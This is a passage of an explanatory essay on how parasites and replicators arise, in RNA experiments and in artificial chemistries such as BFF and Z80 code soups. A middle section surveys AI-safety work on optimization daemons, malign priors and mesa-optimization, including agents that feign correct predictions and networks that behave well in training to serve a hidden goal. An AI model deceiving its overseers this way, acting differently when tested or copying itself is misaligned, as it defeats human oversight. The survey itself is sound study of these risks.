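The only design that would rule this out is one in which the recognition signal is the entire enzyme code, so that any damage to the code also stops the copying. Koonin and colleagues argued that such a host could not last. When there are no parasites, checking the whole sequence is a disadvantage, so hosts whose enzymes check less of it will outcompete the strict ones. There are also many ways to check part of a sequence but only one way to check all of it, so random change tends to lead away from full protection. They applied the same reasoning to every perfect defense, which would have to distinguish hosts from all possible cheats. Once it had eliminated the parasites, it would only be a burden, and hosts would lose it.

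Their equations are the model above with a defense added. A defense of strength e divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + e and the host's by 1 + αe, where α measures the cost. If the parasite is q times shorter than the host and therefore copies q times as fast, and both decay equally quickly, a few parasites fail to invade only if

(1 + e)/(1 + αe) > q.

When α is below 1, the left side never exceeds 1/α, however strong the defense. So a defense can work against a parasite one-ninth as long as its host only if α is below one-ninth.

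In his reviewer's report, which the journal printed with the replies, Yitzhak Pilpel asked whether protection might put almost no burden on the replicator, for instance if the recognition signal lay inside the enzyme's code. Koonin and colleagues replied that the signal and the code must coincide completely. They are right that partial overlap is not enough, but their reply doesn't show that complete overlap has to be a large burden.

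Erik van Nimwegen accepted the evolutionary reasoning but rejected the physical argument. Koonin and colleagues had based their account of the burden of defense on thermodynamics, including Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Van Nimwegen objected that replicators inherently consume energy and that no physical law requires evolution to minimize how much they use. Koonin and colleagues replied that selection favors economy when resources are limited, but they changed "thermodynamic instability" to "evolutionary instability" in several places, including the title.

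Van Nimwegen also saw two loopholes. There might be no small mutation that turns strict recognition into a laxer version that still works. Or perfectly defended hosts might coexist forever with poorly defended ones, whose parasites would keep the defense advantageous. Koonin and colleagues replied that real recognition signals are simple and flexible, and that they saw no evidence that such a mixture was plausible. They also said that they did not claim to have a mathematical proof or to cover every conceivable replicator.

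The argument doesn't seem to need the thermodynamics. The experiments support its first half well, since the RNA repeatedly lost its enzyme code and was still copied. The claim that no defense stays perfect is weaker because it depends on how much defense burdens a replicator, which could differ a lot between media.

Microbes that stop parasites from spreading may also lose a useful exchange of DNA. Bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, pick up DNA from one another. This spreads parasites, but it also helps to replace damaged genes. Without it, harmful mutations accumulate irreversibly, a process called Muller's ratchet. Iranzo, Puigbo and colleagues (2016), in *Inevitability of Genetic Parasites*, calculated the minimum rate of exchange at which parasites persist and compared it with estimates for many groups of microbes. Most groups exchanged DNA often enough for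 parasites to survive in the long term. The calculations also suggested that a population that reduced exchange enough to purge its parasites would accumulate harmful mutations. This explains why parasites persist in cells, not how they first arise, but a similar tradeoff could occur wherever replicators benefit from sharing code.

### What keeps hosts alive

Defense alone doesn't produce stable coexistence in the simple model. Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, analyzed Koonin and colleagues' equations in full and found that an inefficient parasite dies out, while an efficient one wipes out the hosts and then dies out too. Making the parasite more harmful to its host didn't produce lasting coexistence either.

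Berezovskaya and colleagues found that host and parasite could coexist when they removed free space from the parasite's equation, to represent a parasite small enough to get everything it needs from its host. The two populations could then reach steady sizes or cycle indefinitely, but only within a limited range of conditions. If both decay at the same rate, coexistence requires the defense to bring the parasite's copying rate below the host's. One reviewer, Alex Best, thought this version was a more obvious starting point than the original because it is closer to standard models of disease. The researchers concluded that early life probably started innumerable times only to collapse because of parasites.

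These models all assume a well-mixed population. Droplets change the outcome because a parasite can exploit only the hosts in its own droplet. Bansho and colleagues considered a moment with one parasite for every four droplets and one host for every 400. If molecules enter droplets at random, a given host has a 78 percent chance, or e^(−0.25), of being in a droplet without a parasite. The droplet also keeps the enzyme close to the RNA that encoded it, at a concentration at least 40 times higher than in the undivided liquid.

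This protection weakens and recovers in cycles. With three parasites per droplet on average, only about 5 percent of hosts would be free of them, so hosts decline. Repeated dilution then thins out the parasites until most hosts are free of them again. *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* describes a related model in which temporary compartments preserved the enzyme-makers without any selection by an experimenter. But the enzyme-makers stayed abundant only if each compartment started with about one molecule on average.

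Compartments do not guarantee that the RNA will survive. Ichihashi's group moved the system to an automated reactor that kept the droplets flowing and ran it for 5,000 hours. *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* (Yukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that diversity fell and the RNA frequently went extinct. Based on their tests, the researchers attributed the loss of diversity mainly to frequent dilution, which left less time for copying. The extinctions seemed to result from highly competitive parasites and hosts that had become worse at replicating. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) instead emphasizes that the reactor mixed the RNA more often. More mixing would bring the system closer to the well-mixed case, but the reactor changed both mixing and dilution, so comparing these runs with the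 earlier ones cannot separate their effects.

Distance can protect replicators from parasites, just as walls can. In 1991, Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg simulated molecules on a grid. The molecules formed a hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each helps to copy the next, and organized themselves into rotating spiral waves. Parasites that would have destroyed a well-mixed hypercycle drifted outward with the waves and disappeared at the edges.

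Parasites also do poorly in *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration*, which models RNA molecules bound to a surface. The replicators cooperate by helping to produce the nucleotides they all need, and their communities strongly resist invasion by molecules that contribute nothing.

Finally, hosts can evolve to discriminate against parasites. Bansho and colleagues continued their droplet experiment to 215 hours and tested a host from the end. By the rates they measured, its enzyme copied its own RNA about 7 times less efficiently than the original enzyme had copied the original host. But it copied the original parasite about 2,100 times less efficiently than the original enzyme had, so a/k had fallen from about 5 to about 0.02. The hosts had become able to reject parasites but had lost most of their copying efficiency, which would put them at a disadvantage if there were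 no parasites.

### Parasites that drive complexity

The parasites found ways around this defense. Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, extended the experiment to 120 five-hour rounds. Two new classes of parasite appeared late in the run, both longer than the first. When the researchers paired hosts and parasites from different rounds and let them multiply for three hours, the advantage changed sides repeatedly:

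| Host | Parasite | Parasite's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 220 nucleotides, from round 13 | About 200-fold |
| Round 99 | 220 nucleotides, from round 13 | Negligible |
| Round 99 | About 1,000 nucleotides, from round 99 | About 20-fold |
| Round 115 | About 1,000 nucleotides, from round 99 | Less than twofold |
| Round 115 | About 500 nucleotides, from round 115 | About 20-fold |

Both longer parasites had kept part of a site where the enzyme binds, in the middle of the enzyme's code. Furubayashi and colleagues suggested that the hosts' enzyme had evolved to require this site, so it no longer copied parasites that lacked it. If so, the shortest parasite has the advantage only while recognition is simple, and stricter recognition forces parasites to carry more of the host's code. Such a change would move the hosts toward Koonin and colleagues' perfect defense, although they were still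 a long way from it.

Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, extended the same experiment to 240 rounds (1,200 hours). The single original RNA evolved into three lineages of hosts and two of parasites. Their shares of the population fluctuated widely at first, but all five persisted through roughly the last 50 rounds. One host lineage's enzyme copied all five types, and another host relied on it heavily. Two further runs, restarted from round 76, also produced several coexisting lineages, though with different mutations. When the researchers mixed one representative of each lineage in fresh droplets, four of the five kept replicating for at least 22 rounds and one host died out.

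*Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, a follow-up using simulation and experiment, found that networks containing a parasite could sustain all their members over a wider range of conditions than networks of hosts alone. Adding a parasite may therefore be an easier first step toward a complex community than adding a second host.

Computer experiments show in more detail how parasites change the way hosts copy themselves. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, used Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which short programs bind to each other and one copies the other, symbol by symbol. The programs occupied a grid and interacted only with their neighbors. The runs began with a hand-written replicator, and short parasites evolved almost immediately. Hosts also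 became shorter, but then evolved a way to slow down copying.

Slower copying helps because it reduces the advantage of being short. Suppose a host has 60 symbols, a parasite has 20, and each symbol takes one step to copy. The parasite copies three times as fast. If every copying event also includes 100 steps of other work, the host takes 160 steps and the parasite takes 120, so the parasite is only a third faster.

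*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasites* (Sternlieb, 2021), a summary of the preprint, describes 20 runs. In 12 of them, everything died out. The other eight lasted for two million steps, and both the number and the variety of programs increased. In the run that the researchers studied most closely, some hosts evolved to pass control back and forth with the program they were copying, which required the other program to contain matching code. Parasites became rare, the hosts began to lose their defenses, and new parasites evolved from the more complex hosts. Koonin and colleagues predicted this loss of defenses, although one closely studied run cannot show how regularly it happens. Hickinbotham and colleagues told Sternlieb that they had no precise measure of complexity and did not know whether it would keep increasing.

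### What "inevitable" assumes

The argument starts with a working host, so it is no reason to expect replicators to appear in a medium that has none. Given a host, parasites are inevitable only if replicators share copying machinery, copying sometimes introduces errors, and the hosts keep copying for long enough.

A parasite cannot borrow a host's machinery if that machinery isn't shared, although it might still steal energy or other resources. Avida prevents such borrowing by giving each program private memory. Koonin and colleagues' reason for thinking that protection decays does not apply there, because it holds only for protection that hosts inherit and can lose by mutation. Avida's protection is built into the medium, so no mutation in a program can relax it.

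If copying were perfect, hosts would never turn into parasites, and a parasite could come only from outside or arise separately. The enzyme that copies Ichihashi's RNA makes about one error per 100,000 nucleotides, so about 2 percent of host copies contain a mistake, not counting deletions. Van Nimwegen pointed out that the bacterium *E. coli* makes an error in only about one genome copy in 1,000, and that accuracy has no fundamental limit if a system uses enough energy. Koonin and colleagues replied that energy is always finite and that copying individual letters accurately does not prevent the loss of whole genes.

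The chance that a parasite has appeared depends on how many copies have been made, not on how much time has passed. If each copy has a probability u of being a viable parasite, the chance that at least one has appeared after n copies is 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ, or roughly 1 − e^(−un). If u is one in a billion, a million copies give a 0.1 percent chance, while 10 billion make a parasite almost certain. Bansho and colleagues' droplets started with about 6 billion host molecules, and parasites appeared within two rounds. In an earlier long experiment, Ichihashi's group had avoided parasites by keeping the concentration of hosts as low as possible in every round.

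## Optimizers that arise inside searches: the debate since 2016

In a soup, nothing rates the programs, and those that copy themselves well become common. Machine learning, by contrast, searches the possible settings of a neural network for those that score well on a task. Since 2016, AI safety researchers have debated whether such a search could produce something that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Like a spontaneous replicator, it would arise without anyone intending it, but it would not have to copy itself.

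### Optimization daemons

An optimization daemon is an optimizer that arises when a strong search works on another system. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the idea in Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Optimization daemons*, which LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same name dates to about 2016. Wei Dai had raised something similar earlier on a mailing list.

Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain. Natural selection favored DNA that built bodies good at reproducing, and some of that DNA came to build brains that could plan. At first the brains' goals promoted reproduction, so selection kept them. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly, and pursuing their goals no longer reliably spread their genes.

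The worry is that an advanced AI could repeat this by heavily optimizing its own internal parts. If good performance had always coincided with having more free memory, the optimization might produce a component that pursues memory for its own sake and takes over the AI.

Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four safeguards wherever optimization takes place:

- The optimization is reliably too weak to create a daemon.
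- The search covers only things too simple to be daemons.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating reasoning systems outside itself.
- Any reasoning systems it does create share its goals and safety properties.

Restricting the search is like choosing a medium in which replicators cannot exist. Yudkowsky suggested that three-layer neural networks with no feedback connections and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably never contain daemons. He was guessing, whereas Cotler and colleagues proved their result about replicators.

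### Agents inside a universal predictor

Paul Christiano's 2016 version concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. The method starts with every program that outputs a sequence of bits and gives a program ℓ bits long an initial weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so a 990-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 1,000-bit one. It discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far, then predicts the next bit from the weighted outputs of the rest. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and some of them never finish.

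Christiano argued that agents living inside some of these programs could come to control the vote:

1. Some very short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a restatement of the argument, gives the Game of Life as an example of how few rules a rich world needs.
2. In some of these universes, agents with goals evolve.
3. The agents realize that their universe may be a program inside somebody's predictor, and they guess which part of it the program outputs.
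4. They arrange for that part to contain correct predictions, so the program keeps its weight.
5. When a prediction will influence a decision they care about, they change it to suit themselves.

A program that models the real source of the data is at a disadvantage because specifying that source takes many bits. If the data come from a camera, the program has to describe the laws of physics and also pick out one camera on one planet. The agents can instead work out where people are likely to use such predictors for important decisions and aim at those cases. Christiano thought that programs with such agents might plausibly start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight, which is equivalent to a penalty of only 20 to 30 bits.

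The weakest step is the third. In one standard version of the predictor, each program writes to an output tape that it can't read, so nothing inside the simulated universe depends on what the program outputs. If the program has 80 output rules, each of which can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possible sets of rules, or about 10³⁸, and the agents have no evidence about which set is real. They also have a reason not to interfere, because the predictor drops their program after one wrong prediction.

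Christiano replied that the agents could try many possible channels with little effort. The camera is an arbitrary choice too, and he expected far more sets of output rules to pick up a deliberate signal than to record one particular camera. The answer depends on the relative sizes of two weights, which nobody has calculated.

The agents may well reproduce inside their universe, but the program that contains them does not copy itself. The predictor keeps that program because its output matches the data.

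### The smallest circuit

Christiano blamed this problem on "too much compute", since the predictor does not penalize hypotheses for the computation they use, even if they run an entire universe. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks whether the problem disappears when computation is scarce, and specifically whether the smallest Boolean circuit that performs a given task can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that each operate once per answer, so a small circuit also does little computing.

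Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well cannot contain an optimizer with its own goal. A larger circuit might use 1,000 gates to make predictions and another 200 to work out whether predicting well would serve its goal. If the answer is always yes, removing those 200 gates leaves a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions but has no means of deciding to stop predicting well.

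A proof would be difficult because the same gates may do both jobs. In the extreme case, someone could scramble the circuit cryptographically so that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller one. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the proof could not rely on an efficient way to build it. There is also no agreed definition of a daemon.

Some problems seem to require an agent in the solution. If the task is to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, the smallest circuit may have to reproduce the opponent's reasoning. An opponent who plans to play differently after the training games could then make the circuit's later predictions fail. Christiano's question makes most sense if it excludes such problems, but excluding them requires a way to recognize them. A minimal circuit might also itself learn, and that learning could produce a daemon one level down.

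Even a favorable answer would have limited practical use. As Christiano acknowledged, almost all realistic learning methods also favor simple descriptions, and a short description can produce a very long computation.

### Mesa-optimization

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues moved the discussion to neural networks and replaced the word "daemon", which they thought made people imagine something too human. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

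Training a neural network is a search, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer. If the network it produces is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below". The mesa-objective is the goal of the network's own search. Training never sets this goal directly and only favors networks that score well.

Suppose a network is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red things would get the same score. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second network would navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

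A mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network rather than a separate program inside it, so it does not compete with neighboring programs for memory as a parasite does in Tierra.

Hubinger and colleagues used a simple model to explain why training might favor a network that searches. Suppose that a task comes in N different forms, each of which needs a different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Building a network that can do x bits of its own searching uses up f(x) of them. Training must divide the rest among the N forms, while the network can apply all x bits to whichever form it meets. The total for each form is

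(P − f(x))/N + x.

The best x is the one at which f′(x) = N, provided that training can afford it. If P = 100 and f(x) = x², for example, the results are:

| Forms of the task (N) | Best x | Total bits per form | Total without internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Internal search hardly helps with two forms, but with 20 it is best to devote the whole training budget to building the search. In the model, the forms have nothing in common, which exaggerates the effect because real tasks usually share some structure.

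Hubinger and colleagues also expected mesa-optimizers to be more likely when training favors compact solutions, when the network can store intermediate results, and when the task involves predicting people, who are optimizers themselves. Narrow tasks and penalties on running time should make them less likely. Training must also be able to reach a mesa-optimizer through small changes that mostly improve the score, which may be hard if a partial search algorithm is useless.

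### Patterns that steer a search

In 2020, John Wentworth described how a search could be captured without producing a planner. Training by gradient descent resembles a ball rolling down a hilly surface, where lower points mean better scores. The ball responds only to the slope where it is, so a bump can hide a steep drop. Some bumps also steer the ball toward places where similar bumps are higher, which gives that kind of bump more influence over its path. When two bumps push in different directions, the ball follows the stronger one, so over time it may end up confined by features that are good at confining it.

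This kind of selection works even if nothing makes copies. Suppose the slope in each of two directions is proportional to the distance the ball has moved that way. The distances then grow as e^(at) and e^(bt), and their ratio changes as e^((a−b)t), like the ratio between two replicators that multiply at rates a and b. A hand-built surface with overlapping patterns of hills has produced this feedback, but only because its designer made each pattern grow stronger in one direction. It is unclear how often the surfaces in real machine learning have this property.

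Wentworth's examples from nature do involve copying. Chemical reactions tend toward lower free energy, and some early molecules happened to change the barriers between reactions in ways that produced more of those molecules. In some mice, a gene on the Y chromosome causes its carriers to father only sons, all of whom inherit it. The gene leaves twice as many copies in the next generation as the ordinary version, but can endanger the population by making females scarce.

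Douglas Lenat built the program EURISKO to discover useful rules of thumb. One rule entered its own name as the creator of other useful rules, so the system used it more often. It received credit for other rules' success much as a parasite takes its host's resources, but it did not make copies of itself. It also may not have led to a contest between ever more effective cheats.

### Daemons and replicators compared

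| Case | What selects it | Does it copy itself? | Does it pursue a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Reproductive success | Yes, by reproducing | Yes |
| Program containing agents | Correct predictions and short length | No | The agents inside it do |
| Daemon in a minimal circuit | Correct answers and few gates | No | Yes, if one can exist |
| Mesa-optimizer | Training score | No | Yes |
| Self-reinforcing pattern | Influence over the search | Sometimes | Not necessarily |
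| Tierra's 45-instruction parasite | Copying speed | Yes, with a neighbor's code | No |

Humans are both replicators and optimizers, but neither property requires the other. A program could also be both if evolution in a soup produced a replicator able to plan. A trained network with a goal might copy itself if more copies would help it reach that goal and it had access to its own files and a machine to run them on.

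A new replicator has to multiply before it matters, and it may die out before then. A single daemon can matter without copying itself, because the search has already given it computing time and people may act on its output. Preventing programs from copying themselves would therefore not prevent daemons.

Some of the behavior that worries people about daemons can arise without a goal. A mesa-optimizer might behave well in training because it had worked out that doing so served its goal, but in Ofria's Avida experiment, selection alone produced programs that behaved differently when they were being tested.

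### Objections and replies

One argument for expecting a network to learn the wrong goals is that many more goals fit its training than the one its designers intended. But counting goals gives a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each one. Training has inductive biases, which favor some solutions over others that behave the same way. *How likely are malign priors over objectives?*, an unfinished essay, accepts that these biases decide the outcome and that researchers understand them poorly.

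Adami and LaBar's biased sampling in Avida showed that estimates of how often replicators arise have the same problem. A count of possible goals could be at least as misleading, in either direction. The objection therefore removes a reason to be confident that training will go wrong, without showing that it will succeed.

The comparison with evolution has weaknesses too. Evolution selects DNA, which contains only indirect instructions for building a brain, and Hubinger and colleagues suggested that this "information funnel" favors compact general methods such as search. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets each of a network's weights directly. They called the comparison an evocative analogy and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Their main argument relies on varied tasks and pressure for simplicity, neither of which depends on how evolution works. The human brain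 still shows that a search can produce a planner whose goals differ from what the search selects for, but not how often this happens.

Limits on computation count most heavily against agents in a universal predictor. Simulating a universe until life evolves takes an enormous amount of computing, so a predictor that penalizes slow programs would give such agents much less weight. *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) develops an argument of this kind. One proposal assumed that no short program can search much better than by trying every possibility, so a capable agent must be long or slow. But a short standard method solves systems of linear equations far faster than trial and error, and some kinds of intelligence may have similar shortcuts. A time penalty is also less effective against mesa-optimizers, which only have to search well enough to make up for their running time.

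### Planning inside trained networks

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and thought it would be hard to tell whether a network was one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reverse-engineers a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned to play by trial and error, without being given a planning algorithm.

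The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that covers the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them store planned moves. A high number at a certain square in a "right" channel, for example, means that the network plans to push a box right when it reaches that square. The plan forms in several steps:

1. The network marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
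3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with higher numbers suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased what the 59 planning channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by about 58 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by about 11 percent, compared with 41 percent for 37 planning channels picked at random. When the researchers changed the planned box moves by hand, the network took the different action they had chosen in 86 percent of cases. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same kind of mechanism.

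Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The evidence for planning is very strong, but whether the network has an objective of its own is more debatable, because the same numbers serve as both the plan and its rating. These numbers differ from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because they do not depend on a path's length. The network usually prefers short paths only because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers made it take a longer one. This mismatch is harmless, and the network does not copy itself.

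Language models are harder to analyze. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" before "accountant". Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) planned reliably. Models chose "an" less often when the researchers switched off the features that represented the planned word. Making those features five times stronger improved performance on cases the models had got wrong.

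The same models planned much less when they completed rhyming couplets. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that even the larger models built the line to lead up to it. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, did build lines this way.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how easily an observer could overestimate planning. They tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, at the line break in a couplet. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at that point. When they replaced this state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, up to 63 percent of Gemma-3-27B's completions switched to the new rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, which kept relying on the last word of the first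 line.

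## Replicators from random code in 2024, and the 2026 re-examination

In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google created soups of random programs that, unlike those in the Avida searches, ran together and could rewrite one another. Replicators arose in several programming languages, and the researchers concluded that these replicators came mostly from programs modifying themselves and each other. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google group, re-examined that conclusion with a direct test for replicators, and their results support a weaker claim.

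### Tapes, heads and commands

The main soup held 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs, each a tape of 64 bytes. The language, BFF, is an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny language from 1993. BFF replaces Brainfuck's input and output with instructions that copy bytes between two heads moving along the tape, so a program can only change the tape, including its own code.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
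| `<` and `>` | Move head 0 one byte left or right |
| `{` and `}` | Move head 1 one byte left or right |
| `-` and `+` | Subtract one from, or add one to, the byte under head 0 |
| `.` | Copy the byte under head 0 to head 1 |
| `,` | Copy the byte under head 1 to head 0 |
| `[` | If the byte under head 0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the byte under head 0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

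The other 246 values do nothing when the program reaches them, so a random tape has only 2.5 working commands on average.

In each epoch, the system pairs tapes at random, joins each pair end to end, and runs the resulting 128 bytes from the left. Execution ends when the program reaches the end of the tape, needs a matching bracket that doesn't exist, or has read 8,192 characters. The system then cuts the pair in half and returns both tapes to the soup with any changes. In most runs of the experiment, it also randomizes bytes at a rate of 0.024 percent.

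### One replicator at work

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a replicator that had emerged in one of their runs and tidied it up, moving its commands together and blanking out the bytes that did nothing. It begins with `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same characters in reverse order, `]-]>.{[[`. When the system joins it to a tape full of zeros, it copies itself as follows:

1. Both heads start on the first byte. That byte isn't zero, so execution passes straight through the two opening brackets.
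2. `{` moves head 1 one byte to the left. The tape is circular for the heads, so head 1 lands on the last byte of the other tape.
3. `.` copies the byte under head 0 to head 1.
4. `>` moves head 0 one byte to the right.
5. `]` tests the new byte under head 0. Since it isn't zero, execution jumps back and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The first byte goes to position 128, the second to position 127, and so on. After about 256 steps, the second tape holds the whole program in reverse. The program is a palindrome, so the reversed copy is identical to the original. The loop keeps running until it reaches the limit, but from then on it only writes the copy back over the original, which changes nothing.

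The outer pair of brackets protects the copying from zeros in the program's own code. The inner loop stops if head 0 reaches a zero. The `-` command then changes the zero to 255, and the outer `]` restarts the copying.

### Measuring takeover by compression

At the time, the researchers had no good way to tell whether a single tape was a replicator. A program might copy only its working part, or copy it to a different position. They looked for signs of takeover in the soup as a whole, using a measure they called high-order entropy. For a string of n bytes, it is

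H − K/n.

H is the Shannon entropy of the byte frequencies, in bits per byte, and ignores the order of the bytes. K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string, and reflects any pattern in it. No algorithm can calculate K in general, so the researchers instead used the size of the soup after compressing it with brotli, a standard compression program.

In a random soup, all 256 byte values are about equally common, so H is 8. Compression saves nothing, so K/n is also 8 and the score is zero. A soup of one repeated byte also scores zero, because H is zero. If one replicator has filled the soup and its tape uses 16 values equally often, H is 4, the soup compresses to almost nothing, and the score is close to 4.

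The researchers checked the compression measure in one run by giving each of the 8.4 million initial bytes its own label, which programs copied along with the byte. In a run without a takeover, the number of different labels fell gradually to about 3 million and stayed there. During a takeover, it dropped suddenly when the compression measure jumped.

### How often replicators took over

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did 1,000 runs of each of four kinds:

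| Type of run | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random start, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| One replicator added | 128 | 22% |

The runs without mutation are the best evidence that programs can produce replicators by running and rewriting one another. After the start, only the programs themselves changed any bytes, and the researchers had also fixed the sequence of pairings so that it added no new randomness. They were surprised that these runs did better than the standard ones and did not explain why. But mutation can also help, since higher rates made takeovers happen sooner in another set of experiments.

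The short runs tested whether the replicators had been there from the start. Only three in 1,000 had a takeover, so this was evidently rare. The comparison with the long runs is less informative about how replicators arise later. If the chance of a takeover were the same in every epoch, a 40 percent chance over 16,000 epochs would mean a chance of about 0.4 percent over 128, or 1 − 0.6^(128/16,000), which is close to the observed 0.3 percent. A blind search given 125 times as long would therefore have produced much the same pair of figures.

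The seeded runs began with one copy of the palindrome described above. It usually failed, even though it copies itself reliably when it runs first. Half the time it is on the right, so the other tape's code runs first. If the left tape has no commands and no zeros, execution passes through it and enters the replicator's loop with both heads still on the left tape's first byte. The loop then copies the left tape, in reverse, over the replicator, and has destroyed 59 of the replicator's 64 bytes by the time it overwrites its own closing bracket.

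### Zero-poisoning

A replicator can die out even after spreading widely. In one run, the first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355 and multiplied rapidly, filling the ends of tapes with zeros. Then almost all copying stopped. Later, a different family of replicators arose and took over the soup.

Agüera y Arcas's co-authors Ettore Randazzo and Luca Versari explained the extinction in an interview. In BFF, a loop continues only if the byte under head 0 is not zero. The first replicator used head 0 for writing, so it tested the byte it was about to overwrite and stopped if that byte was zero. It did not test the bytes it read, so it could copy zeros but not overwrite them, which is probably why they accumulated.

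The later family used head 0 for reading, so zeros on the other tape no longer affected it. It was vulnerable only to zeros in its own code, so a single copy without zeros was enough for the family to survive.

Most runs had no such extinction. But one of the two co-authors suspected that other replicators had appeared in this run and died out before they spread far enough for anyone to notice. The compression measure could not have detected them.

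### Grids and long tapes

Replicators also arose when programs could interact only with their neighbors. The researchers arranged 32,400 tapes in a grid of 240 by 135 and let each one pair only with tapes up to two cells away in either direction. In a well-mixed soup, a replicator can at best double its numbers every epoch, so it could fill 32,400 tapes in about 15 epochs. On the grid, it advances at most two cells per epoch, so a replicator starting at the center needs at least 60 epochs to reach the far edges.

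Slower spread gives different replicators time to establish themselves in different places. They then compete along the borders between their territories.

In another version, all the code sat on one tape of 65,536 bytes, and the system repeatedly started execution at a random point. The kind of replicator that appeared depended on a seemingly minor detail, the starting positions of the two heads. If both heads started at the same point as execution, trivial copiers without a loop quickly filled the tape. Replicators with loops emerged when head 1 started slightly further along, for example by 12 or 16 bytes.

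### Forth and two real processors

Replicators arose more easily in a version of Forth, a language in which commands pass values to one another on a stack. They took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. A single byte can be a replicator in this version. If a tape begins with the command byte 0C and the stack is empty, running that byte copies it to the first byte of the other tape. About one random tape in 256 begins with 0C, so a soup of 2¹⁷ tapes would contain around 512 of these copiers at the start. Replicators that copied a whole tape soon evolved and built on them.

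The same instruction set, with slight changes, produced no replicators from random code on a single long tape, although a hand-written replicator filled the tape and persisted. With another set of Forth instructions, replicators that spread only locally appeared within seconds. Replicators able to take over the tape followed after about a minute, or 180 billion executed instructions.

The researchers also used the instruction set of the Zilog Z80, a processor from 1976 that was common in home computers. Programs of 16 bytes sat on a grid, and the system repeatedly joined two neighbors and ran the pair for 256 steps. The first replicators used the Z80's stack, which begins at the end of memory, so when the program on the left pushed a value onto the stack, it wrote to the program on the right. Several variants often coexisted for a time. Replicators that used LDIR or LDDR, Z80 instructions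 that copy a whole block of memory, then displaced them.

Ray had thought real machine code too brittle to evolve, and the Z80 replicators are evidence against that as a general rule. But the researchers had removed much of the brittleness by giving programs two advantages they would not have on an ordinary computer. The simulated processor converted every address into one of the 32 bytes in the pair, so a random program could never fail by reaching outside its memory. The processor also started afresh for each pair.

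The Intel 8080, an older relative of the Z80, produced only the simplest kind of replicator, hardly more complex than Core War's Imp. The two-byte pattern 01 C5 repeated throughout a long tape. The byte 01 loads the next two bytes into a pair of registers, and C5 writes those registers to memory. In a long run of 01 C5 01 C5, the two bytes after each 01 are C5 and 01, so each write adds another piece of the same pattern. If execution starts on C5, it writes two harmless zeros. No replicator with a loop appeared, possibly because this one already worked so well.

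### The failure in SUBLEQ

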